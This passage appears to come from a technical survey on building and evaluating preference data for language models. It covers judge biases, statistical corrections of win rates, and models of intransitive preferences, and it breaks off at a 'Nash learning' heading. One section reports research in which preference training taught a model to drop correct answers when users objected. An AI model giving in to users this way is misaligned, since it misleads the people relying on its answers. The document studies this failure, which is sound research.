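Huang and Goyal compared several constructions using the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

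| Source of the responses | How the winner was chosen | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model being trained, five samples | Reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, five samples | Reward model | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B, five samples | Reward model | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, one sample each | Reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
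| Gemma and Mistral, one sample each | Gemma always wins | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The last two rows use identical texts. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of the pairs, so always choosing Gemma reversed about 30% of the labels. This lowered Llama-3.2's score by nearly ten points. The comparison between sources is less controlled, because the single-source rows had five samples to choose from and the mixed rows had only one from each model.

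A fixed source also makes irrelevant habits predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. Suppose a share p_c of the chosen model's responses have some feature, such as bold text, and a share p_r of the rejected model's responses have it. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, and guesses at random when both or neither response has it, will be right with probability

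accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the chosen model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%. Picking the response with bold text, and guessing at random when both or neither have it, then identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models will not reduce this accuracy, but drawing from many models can, because the model that uses more bold text will sometimes lose. Overall accuracy can also miss a habit that varies by subject. If the chosen model uses bold 40 percentage points more often than the rejected model in mathematics and 40 points less often in programming, the overall accuracy may be 50%, even though bold text can be used to predict the winner with 70% accuracy within each subject.

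Length was the easiest difference to exploit. The chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in a dataset built with many models and a judge, 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and 48% of pairs from two OLMo 2 models. Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on datasets built from the same prompts. The judged data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. For three of the four models tested, data from nine models without a judge gave better results than data from single pairs, but worse results than the judged data.

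These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding that data from a single pair of models can match judged data. The studies used different generators and trained mostly different models, and neither isolates the reason for the conflict. Curci and colleagues changed the responses as well as the labels, so their result doesn't show how much a judge would have helped with the same responses.

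He and colleagues separated the two problems by keeping high-rated responses as winners and low-rated ones as losers while varying which models wrote them. Models scored 29.4 on average when the trained model's own responses could be either winners or losers when paired with other models' responses. The average fell to 23.4 when its own responses always won and to 15.9 when they always lost. The labels matched the judge's ratings throughout, so wrong labels can't explain the drop.

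Training can also exaggerate a small difference between paired responses far beyond anything in the data. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on pairs in which the chosen response had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. The number of such sections the model wrote per response rose from 5.9 to 81 on average. When both responses in each pair had three sections, the number barely changed.

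### Cost, agreement and inherited habits

Labeling Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or about four cents a prompt. One human label per prompt, at 50 cents each, would have cost about $136,000.

Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 55–58% of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with each student on 59–61%. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students on 68.6% of pairs, while each student agreed with the majority of the other two students and GPT-4 on 60–63%. But on reasoning tasks, GPT-4 declared fewer ties than people did and underrated one of the models compared with an expert's check of the answers.

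Agreement was higher when Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six language models judge 300 pairs. The students agreed with each other 77–80% of the time, and the models 90–96%. High agreement between models could mean that they are accurate or that they share biases. If every pair has one better response and all errors are independent, these rates imply that a model and a person should agree about 85% of the time. The actual average was 83%. Shared biases therefore explain little of the models' agreement on these pairs, though they may matter more when responses are closer in quality. People can label a sample of such closer pairs to measure a model judge's errors on them.

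Preference data can pass on habits that are not visible in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the preference data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model. The data include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response is chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, 125,000 pairs of responses from 23 models judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. In the researchers' test, a simulated user objected after the model had answered a factual question correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

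Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When one model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers, the score that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing a text and the second's. This score rewards any habit more common in the first model. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and reversing their labels lowered this to 0.6%. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised the rate less than half as much as the full dataset did. When many models can supply the winner, the chosen responses are less likely to come mainly from one that gives in easily. But stronger models tend to give in more often, so training on the answers a judge considers better can still pass on some of the habit.

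Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the whole dataset in which a user corrected a fact, and the chosen response did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs with a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviours had only a weak effect. Someone checking the pairs one by one would have found nothing wrong with them, and the habit became apparent only when the researchers tested the trained model.

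## Model judges checked against human votes: correcting an estimated win rate

Chatbot Arena needs at least a thousand human votes to rate a model. A model judge can compare as many responses at little cost, so developers often estimate win rates without human votes. AlpacaEval, an automatic test released in 2023, has a fixed set of prompts and an anchor response to each. The judge compares a new model's response to each prompt with the anchor response, and the raw win rate is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the new model's response. Adding prompts makes this a more precise estimate of how often the judge prefers the model, but doesn't correct for differences between the judge's preferences and people's.

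### Length, formatting and family

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equally good content. It always preferred the more elaborate answer and, when the answers differed in formatting, the formatted one. But it penalised obvious filler, so the bias is towards apparent substance rather than length itself.

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is meant to remove this bias. According to *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026), the method models the judge's preference as a function of the difference in length, then predicts the preference for responses of equal length. Like Arena's style adjustment, it can treat a real difference in quality as bias. Suppose a model wins 75% of the time on the 80% of prompts where its response is longer than the anchor's, and 45% of the time on the 20% where it is shorter. Its raw win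 rate is 69%, and its length-controlled win rate is 61%.

Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more each judge preferred a related model than people did, then subtracted the same difference for six control judges. The subtraction corrects for biases unrelated to family, since every judge might overrate a model that writes long answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 percentage points, GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7.6. This bias can affect an AlpacaEval-style test whenever the judge is related to either the model being tested or the anchor.

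### Showing both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies the common rule that a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and otherwise the pair is a tie. This can produce many ties. In *WARP* (2026), which used a similar rule with five judges, Claude Sonnet 4 tied on 46% of comparisons.

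Swapping the order keeps position from favoring either response, but it can still distort the win rate. Suppose a judge would prefer A 70% of the time if order had no effect, which is a score lead of 0.85, and being shown first adds 1 to a response's lead. The judge then prefers A 86% of the time when A comes first and 46% when it comes second. The average is 66%, and counting a tie, where each response wins once, as half a win gives the same figure. Leaving ties out gives 84%, because A's odds of winning both comparisons rather than losing both are the square of its odds without an order effect. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, recommend estimating the order effect as a separate term in the Bradley–Terry model, which would recover the 70%.

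Swapping the order of the two responses does not correct a judge's bias toward longer ones, because the longer response is longer in both orders. Xu and colleagues had several biased judges compare 30 answers and checked how many of the five best reached the top five. Counting wins put 61% of them there, and so did a majority vote over both orders.

### From the judge's preference to people's

A sample of human labels can correct the raw win rate without revealing why the judge errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses two numbers:

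- sensitivity, q1: when people prefer the model's response, the probability that the judge does too
- specificity, q0: when people prefer the anchor's response, the probability that the judge does too

Let w be the true win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model. The judge awards the model a share q1 of the comparisons it deserves to win and, by mistake, a share 1 − q0 of those it deserves to lose:

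raw rate = q1 · w + (1 − q0) · (1 − w) = (q0 + q1 − 1) · w + (1 − q0)

Solving for w gives the correction:

w = (raw rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, a raw win rate of 60% is corrected to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. To check this, suppose people prefer the model on 50 of 100 prompts. The judge recognises 45 of those 50 wins and mistakes 15 of the 50 losses for wins, giving 60 in total.

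The size and direction of the error depend on the true win rate. With the same judge, a model with a true win rate of 25% would get a raw rate of 45%, one with 75% would get 75%, and one with 90% would get 84%. The judge also makes models look more alike than they are, since a real improvement of 10 points raises the raw rate by only 6.

The correction requires q0 + q1 to be greater than 1. A judge that chooses by coin flip has q0 = q1 = 0.5, so its raw rate is 50% for every model and can't be used to estimate the true win rate.

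### How many human labels it takes

Researchers have to estimate q0 and q1 from pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. If people preferred the model in m1 of these pairs and the anchor in m0, and the judge also compared n new pairs, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

[raw rate · (1 − raw rate) / n + (1 − w)² · q0(1 − q0) / m0 + w² · q1(1 − q1) / m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

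In the example, with 1,000 new pairs and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval is 50% ± 10 points. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 60% ± 3 points, which is narrower but misses the true value. Even with unlimited new comparisons, the correct interval would be ± 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

The human labels could also estimate the win rate directly, without a judge. To get within 5 points of a true win rate of 50%, an evaluator needs about 384 human labels. The next table gives the number needed to correct a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of pair and has compared an unlimited number of responses:

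| Judge's accuracy (q0 = q1) | Human labels needed for ± 5 points |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 2,000 |
| 80% | about 680 |
| 90% | about 220 |
| 95% | about 90 |

The judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 would need about 640, more than asking people alone would. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with q0 = q1 saves human labels only if its accuracy is above about 85% and the true win rate isn't too close to 0% or 100%. At 90% accuracy, the win rate must lie between about 17% and 83%.

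Lee and colleagues give a more optimistic example, in which about 200 labels bring the interval's full width below 10 points, but their own formula gives a width of about 13 points. The raw rate in the example is also 30%, which implies a true win rate of zero with these values of q0 and q1.

They also suggest starting with ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. This is harder for preferences than for questions with known answers, because nobody knows which response people prefer until someone has paid for the label.

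### The test on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real votes. They took six early chatbots from Chatbot Arena, paired each with randomly chosen opponents, and treated visitors' votes as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. They split the pairs at random 100 times, each time using 10% to estimate q0 and q1 and the other 90% to calculate the raw win rate. The raw rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of splits, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

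Such wide intervals can put models in the wrong order. Alpaca-13B's true win rate was 35.8% and FastChat-T5's was 30.0%, so a modest error in either could reverse them. With three other judges, Lee and colleagues counted how often the estimates put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Pairs with human labels | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
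| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was usually right, and correcting it with few labels added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With four times as many labels, the correction helped.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to reduce the number of human labels needed, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Accuracy of 85% is hard to reach on chatbot votes because people disagree with each other. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a judge that always picks the more popular response matches only 70% of individual votes.

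### Divided opinion and shifting data

Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that each pair has one settled human label, either because people agree or because some fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. This assumption matters most when the human-labelled pairs differ from the test pairs, which is also when the correction differs most from its main alternative.

That rival is prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. In its simplest form, it measures how far the judge's win rate is from people's in the labelled sample and shifts the test result by the same amount. PPI++, a later version, multiplies the judge's results by an adjustable weight λ:

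estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate in the test − judge's rate in the sample)

The simple form has λ = 1. Suppose the judge again has q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, and the test has a true win rate of 50% and a raw rate of 60%. The labelled sample may come from an easier or harder set of comparisons:

| People's rate in the sample | Judge's rate in the sample | Simple prediction-powered estimate | Lee and colleagues' correction |
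|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 60% | 50% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their correction stays accurate because q0 and q1 are the same in the sample and the test, while the judge's average error changes with the win rate.

The result can reverse when people disagree about which response is better. Suppose people split 70 to 30 over every pair, and the judge always picks the more popular response. In the labelled sample, the model's response is more popular in half the pairs, and comparing the judge with one vote per pair gives q0 = q1 = 0.7. In the test, the model's response is more popular in 80% of pairs, so the judge reports a win rate of 80%. The true win rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 125%, which is impossible. PPI++ chooses the λ that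 minimises the variance, here 0.4, and gives 50% + 0.4 × (80% − 50%) = 62%, the true win rate.

In this example, 70% of people agree with the judge after each verdict, in both the sample and the test. The judge's q0 and q1 change in the test because they depend on how many pairs favour the model. Real votes probably mix settled judgements with divided opinion, so neither method is safe in general when the data shift. Both work if the labelled pairs are a random sample of the test pairs.

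### Reusing human labels for another model

A judge's error rates can depend on which model it is judging, so values of q0 and q1 estimated on one model may not hold for another. A judge that favours length will correctly label most of a wordy model's deserved wins but miss many of its deserved losses, so q1 will be high and q0 low. For a terse model, q1 will be low and q0 high.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reusing one correction for different models can fail. The judge marked answers to MMLU-Pro as right or wrong. Because MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, the models' true accuracy was known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw results put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared between the two models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval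 of 19 to 49. In mathematics, where the two models were practically equal, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

The problem comes from the denominator, q0 + q1 − 1 (Youden's J). Dividing by a small J magnifies any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models. For the biology answers, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model does better because it gives a poor judge a λ near zero, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. It estimated that Gemma was 14.9 points ahead in biology, which overstates its lead by about ten points, and 0.9 points behind in mathematics.

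PPI++ has no such protection if it has to reuse labels from another model. Fiedler shows that if q0 and q1 are constant, PPI++ is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which turns it into the formula Lee and colleagues use. Fiedler recommends reporting q0, q1 and J for each model, and weakening the conclusion when J is low or differs between models.

### Why more comparisons cannot reveal a taste for length

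Human labels are expensive, so many evaluators try to remove a judge's bias with a statistical model of its verdicts alone. Xu and colleagues examine the obvious choice, a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for length and position. If response a appears first,

p(judge prefers a to b) = σ(r_a − r_b + c · (L_a − L_b) + k)

where r is the quality of a response, L its length, c the judge's taste for length and k the advantage of being first. Xu and colleagues prove that if every response has its own free quality score, no number of comparisons can determine c. Pick any number t, add t · L to the quality of every response, and replace c with c − t. The difference in scores becomes

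(r_a + t · L_a) − (r_b + t · L_b) + (c − t) · (L_a − L_b) = r_a − r_b + c · (L_a − L_b)

Every probability stays the same, so the verdicts fit both sets of values equally well. For example, a judge may choose a short answer and a long one equally often because the answers are equally good and it has no length bias, or because its bias toward long answers offsets the short answer's higher quality.

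Length-controlled win rates and Arena's style adjustment avoid this problem by giving each model one score for all its responses. This in effect assumes that a model's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones.

When each response has its own score, software still prints an estimate of c because the fitting method usually includes a mild penalty on large values. Xu and colleagues show that this penalty causes any part of a response's apparent quality that varies with its length to be counted as bias, which amounts to assuming that quality and length are unrelated. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, they found that changing c and refitting the quality scores left the fit unchanged to four decimal places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

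### Fifteen judges, with and without the correction

To see when the assumption helps, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements. Each set had five fully correct answers, and empty elaboration was added to answers regardless of their quality, so quality and length really were unrelated. Fifteen judges compared the answers in both orders. The table shows the share of the five best answers that reached the top five for some of the judges:

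| Judge | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

The correction improved five cheap judges by 20 to 32 points, although only Llama and Qwen had enough sets of answers for a statistically significant result. It did not improve the strongest judges. Claude Haiku slightly preferred shorter answers, and the correction made its ranking a little worse.

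The correction also does harm when longer answers are better. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human quality ratings, it lowered the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%. In simulations, it stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

### Two ways to separate quality from length

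One remedy is to collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials. The trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6% of sets. The check is cautious, and a helpful correction passed it in only 34% of trials with ten labels and 59% with forty.

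Researchers can also use trusted labels to estimate the correction itself. In one part of LLMBar, a test designed to fool judges with attractive but worse answers, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the trusted labels, raised the judge's agreement with those labels from 58% to 86%.

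The other remedy is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. The quality scores then cancel:

p(judge prefers the long version, shown first) = σ(c · (L_long − L_short) + k)

Suppose a judge picks the long version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the effect of length, and half their difference, 0.49, is the effect of position. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues could estimate c from the verdicts alone using this design, and more answers gave stronger evidence. However, the design requires rewriting the responses, and it works only if the longer version is no more useful to a reader than the shorter one.

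Position is easier to separate from quality because a response can appear first in one comparison and second in another, while its length stays the same. Cai and colleagues show that the judge doesn't even have to see any pair in both orders. Suppose A appears before B in one comparison, B before C in another, and C before A in a third. Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves three times the order effect:

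(A − B + k) + (B − C + k) + (C − A + k) = 3k

### How much bias the strongest judges still have

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from 2026 language models, but it found length bias in all five models it tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It also found little position bias in Anthropic's models, averaging 0.020, but it measured a length bias below 0.011 for every judge.

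The studies' results on length probably differ because they measure length bias differently. GPT-4o-mini had the largest length bias in *Reliability without Validity*, at only 0.010, but it chose the more elaborate answer every time in Xu and colleagues' pairs with equal content. A judge with a very low length bias on one test may therefore still favor longer answers when the content is equally good.

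The evidence on position is also more mixed than the first two studies suggest. Xu and colleagues estimated k at 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.95 for GPT-5.1, which means the models would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% and 72% of the time. These estimates come from one set of answers for Claude and three for GPT-5.1. Both models still found all the best answers, so order seems to have mattered mainly when answers were close in quality. Close pairs are common when a developer compares two versions of the same model, so an evaluator should still show the judge both orders in those comparisons.

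### Learning corrections from human labels

Newer methods use human labels to correct a judge in more detail than a single q0 and q1 allow. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* adjusts the judge's output probabilities until they match human choices within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where the first response is longer or comes from a model in the judge's own family. It can find such groups from a numerical representation of the two texts, without a list of known biases.

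The researchers tested it on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. It reduced the unadjusted judge's calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The judge's accuracy in predicting human choices rose by 4.6 points on average, and on one set of Chatbot Arena votes it rose from about 63% to 68%. Specifying which biases to look for reduced the errors further, especially for length. But the method learned from four fifths of the human labels in each dataset, or about 43,000 for the Arena votes. The experiments also don't show how much it would improve a stronger judge.

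Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, needs far fewer human labels because it uses them mainly to adjust a ranking that several judges have already produced. It estimates each judge's order effect, combines the judges' scores for the models into a consensus, and then uses human votes to set the scale of the score differences. An adaptive version also uses the votes to change the consensus when the judges' evidence is weak. In a test with 20 models from Chatbot Arena and 21 judges, most of them open models, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes even with few labels. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to human votes alone needed 800 labels before it reliably gave finite scores.

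Judges can still share a mistake, which then remains in their consensus. People's votes on non-English Chatbot Arena prompts did not fit the judges' overall ranking. The mismatch largely disappeared when Cai and colleagues recalculated the consensus using only the judges' verdicts on those prompts.

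## Three responses in a cycle: preferences that no single score can represent

Arena's ranking, most reward models and DIAL's consensus of judges all use one score for each model or response. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Preferences with this property are called transitive. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) list transitivity and the ability to compare any two options as the assumptions behind a single reward function. A group's preferences can be intransitive even when each member's are transitive.

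Suppose three responses to the trousers prompt recommend sewing on a patch (A), going to a tailor (B) and buying an iron-on patch (C). Three people rank them:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. If a collector picks one of the three people at random for each label, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

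Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the same three rankings in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. These rankings are known as the Condorcet paradox, after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) trace the observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

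Now fit a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. The best fit has to match these totals, which it does by giving all three responses the same score and every pair a probability of 1/2. Measured with natural logarithms, in units called nats, the average loss per comparison is

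loss with equal scores = −ln(1/2) = 0.6931

loss with the true probabilities = −(2/3) · ln(2/3) − (1/3) · ln(1/3) = 0.6365

The model's average loss is therefore about 0.057 nats per comparison higher than if it predicted the true probabilities, and no other scores would lower it. Giving A a lead of 0.2 over B, and B the same lead over C, improves two predictions. But it also puts C 0.4 behind A, which worsens the third prediction enough to raise the average loss from 0.693 to 0.703 nats.

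A loss of 0.057 nats per label is small, but it adds up. A typical set of 100 labels is about 290 times as probable under the true probabilities as under the fitted ones. The cycle is therefore detectable from the labels but not from the scores, which would be the same if everyone liked the three responses equally.

### When scores can represent the labels

Pukdee and colleagues start from the triples instead of assuming that scores exist. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of triples in which y is the chosen response to prompt x and y′ the rejected one. The preference probability that the triples encode is

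p(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

They prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly if and only if each response has a positive number h(x, y) such that, for every pair in the data,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The left side is the odds of y over y′, h is the response's strength, and the logarithm of h is its score. In the cycle, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are each 2, so their product is 8. But the product of the right sides is

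h(A)/h(B) · h(B)/h(C) · h(C)/h(A) = 1

No choice of h can satisfy all three equations.

The condition can also fail without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply that A beats C 78% of the time, so no scores match all three figures, although scores can still put the responses in the right order. Liu, Long and colleagues require only the right order, and prove that if there are no exact ties, scores that give it exist whenever there is no cycle. Checking every set of three responses is enough to rule out cycles, because any set with a longer cycle also has a cycle of three.

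Training still produces scores when the ratio condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues show that these scores give the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The proof groups together all the triples for one pair, whichever response won. If p is the observed preference probability and q is the model's prediction, the average loss for the pair is

−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q) = [−p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)] + KL(p, q)

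The part in brackets doesn't depend on the scores, so minimising the total loss means minimising the weighted average of the remaining terms, the Kullback–Leibler divergences. Each divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In the cycle, the part in brackets is 0.6365 and the divergence is 0.0566.

The weights can determine the ranking. If the dataset has ten times as many labels for A against B as for each other pair, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last. It gives A a 64% chance of beating B, which is nearly right, but gives B against C and C against A only a 43% chance each. With ten times as many labels for B against C instead, B would come first, even though Ana, Ben and Cleo's preferences are the same. Arena reweights votes so that the ranking doesn't depend on how often each pair is compared.

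### Data that always fit the model

Some datasets satisfy the ratio condition because of how developers build them. Suppose the developer draws the chosen response from one source, p₊, and independently draws the rejected response from another, p₋. Pairing a strong model's responses with a weak model's does this. The odds of y over y′ are then

[p₊(y | x) · p₋(y′ | x)] / [p₊(y′ | x) · p₋(y | x)]

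This equals h(x, y) / h(x, y′) if h is p₊ divided by p₋. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that such data always fit the Bradley–Terry model, with the score

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

For example, suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and the weak model writes them with 20%, 30% and 50%. The scores are 0.92, 0 and −0.92. A is chosen and C rejected in 25% of triples, and the reverse happens in 4%. A therefore beats C in 25/29, or 86%, of their comparisons, as the score gap of 1.83 predicts.

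When the labels in a preference dataset depend only on the sources of the responses, a good fit to the data is not evidence that people's preferences are transitive. The same log ratio rewarded Qwen3-32B's habit of giving in to objections.

The cycle depends entirely on which rejected response is paired with each chosen one, so shuffling the rejected responses among the cycle's triples would destroy it. Each response makes up a third of the chosen column and a third of the rejected column, so after the shuffle every score is log 1, or zero.

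The theorem has a partial converse. If Bradley–Terry scores can represent a dataset's preference probabilities, some pair of independent sources would produce the same probabilities. The data need not come from such sources, and usually don't when a labeller picks between two samples.

### Margins and links between comparisons

Even when the right scores exist, recovering them takes far fewer labels with some datasets than with others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two reasons, one of which is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. A model orders the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap.

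The other factor is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the responses. It is high if any two noticeably different sets of scores lead to different predictions for the pairs in the data. The bound on the average squared error in score gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity. If three responses each have their own score, dividing the labels equally among all three pairs gives twice the connectivity of dividing them equally between A–B and B–C. If nobody compares C with anything, connectivity is zero, and C's score relative to A and B can't be determined, however many labels compare A with B.

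Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural network. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy most when there were few triples. Drawing the rejected items almost entirely from the best or the worst lowered connectivity, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. But multiplying all the scores to widen the margins also lowered connectivity, so a developer can't simply maximise both margins and connectivity. Choosing the rejected items to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

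### Models that can represent a cycle

The simplest alternative is a direct pairwise model, which takes the prompt and both responses and outputs a preference probability. It can give 2/3 for each pair in the cycle because its outputs don't have to match a single set of scores. But 16 responses form 120 pairs to compare, whereas a reward model needs only 16 scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the output depends on the order of the two responses, even when that order is shuffled during training.

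Their own alternative, the General Preference Model, gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the two-dimensional version, the log-odds of response i over response j are

s(i ≻ j) = λ · (v_i rotated by 90°) · v_j = λ · sin(angle of v_j − angle of v_i)

where the vectors have length 1 and λ is a positive number that depends on the prompt. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

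To represent the cycle, place the vectors 120 degrees apart:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

The turns from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are all 120 degrees, so each comparison has log-odds of λ · 0.866. With λ = 0.80, the log-odds are 0.693 and the probability is 2/3. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the vectors are (score, 1) instead of having length 1, so their endpoints lie on a straight line. With enough dimensions, the General Preference Model can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and it still processes each response only once.

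Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with artificial cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings. In one, honesty ratings decide the first pair, truthfulness ratings the second and helpfulness ratings the third. Their model predicted 100% of the labels in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted 50% to 63%. No ranking of three responses can get more than two of a cycle's three comparisons right, so the reward models could not have exceeded 67%. These results show that the new model can learn cycles, but they don't show that cycles are common in ordinary data.

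On RewardBench, the General Preference Model's gain was 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model but only 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one (91.9 against 90.6). Both gains use whichever of four vector sizes scored best on that same test, which slightly favours the General Preference Model. The researchers also trained language models with both kinds of preference model. After three rounds, the language models trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval in all four settings, but they had lower length-controlled win rates in all four and wrote longer responses. Some of the General Preference Model's apparent advantage may therefore come from length.

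Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness. Suppose people prefer a fourth response, D, to A, B and C. In two dimensions, the vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so D's log-odds against them also add up to zero and can't all be positive. Extra dimensions fix this example, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is a larger cycle that causes the same problem. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

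s(i ≻ j) = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic part

A, B and C can then share a score of 0 while D has a score of 2. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.23 percentage points.

### Nash learning

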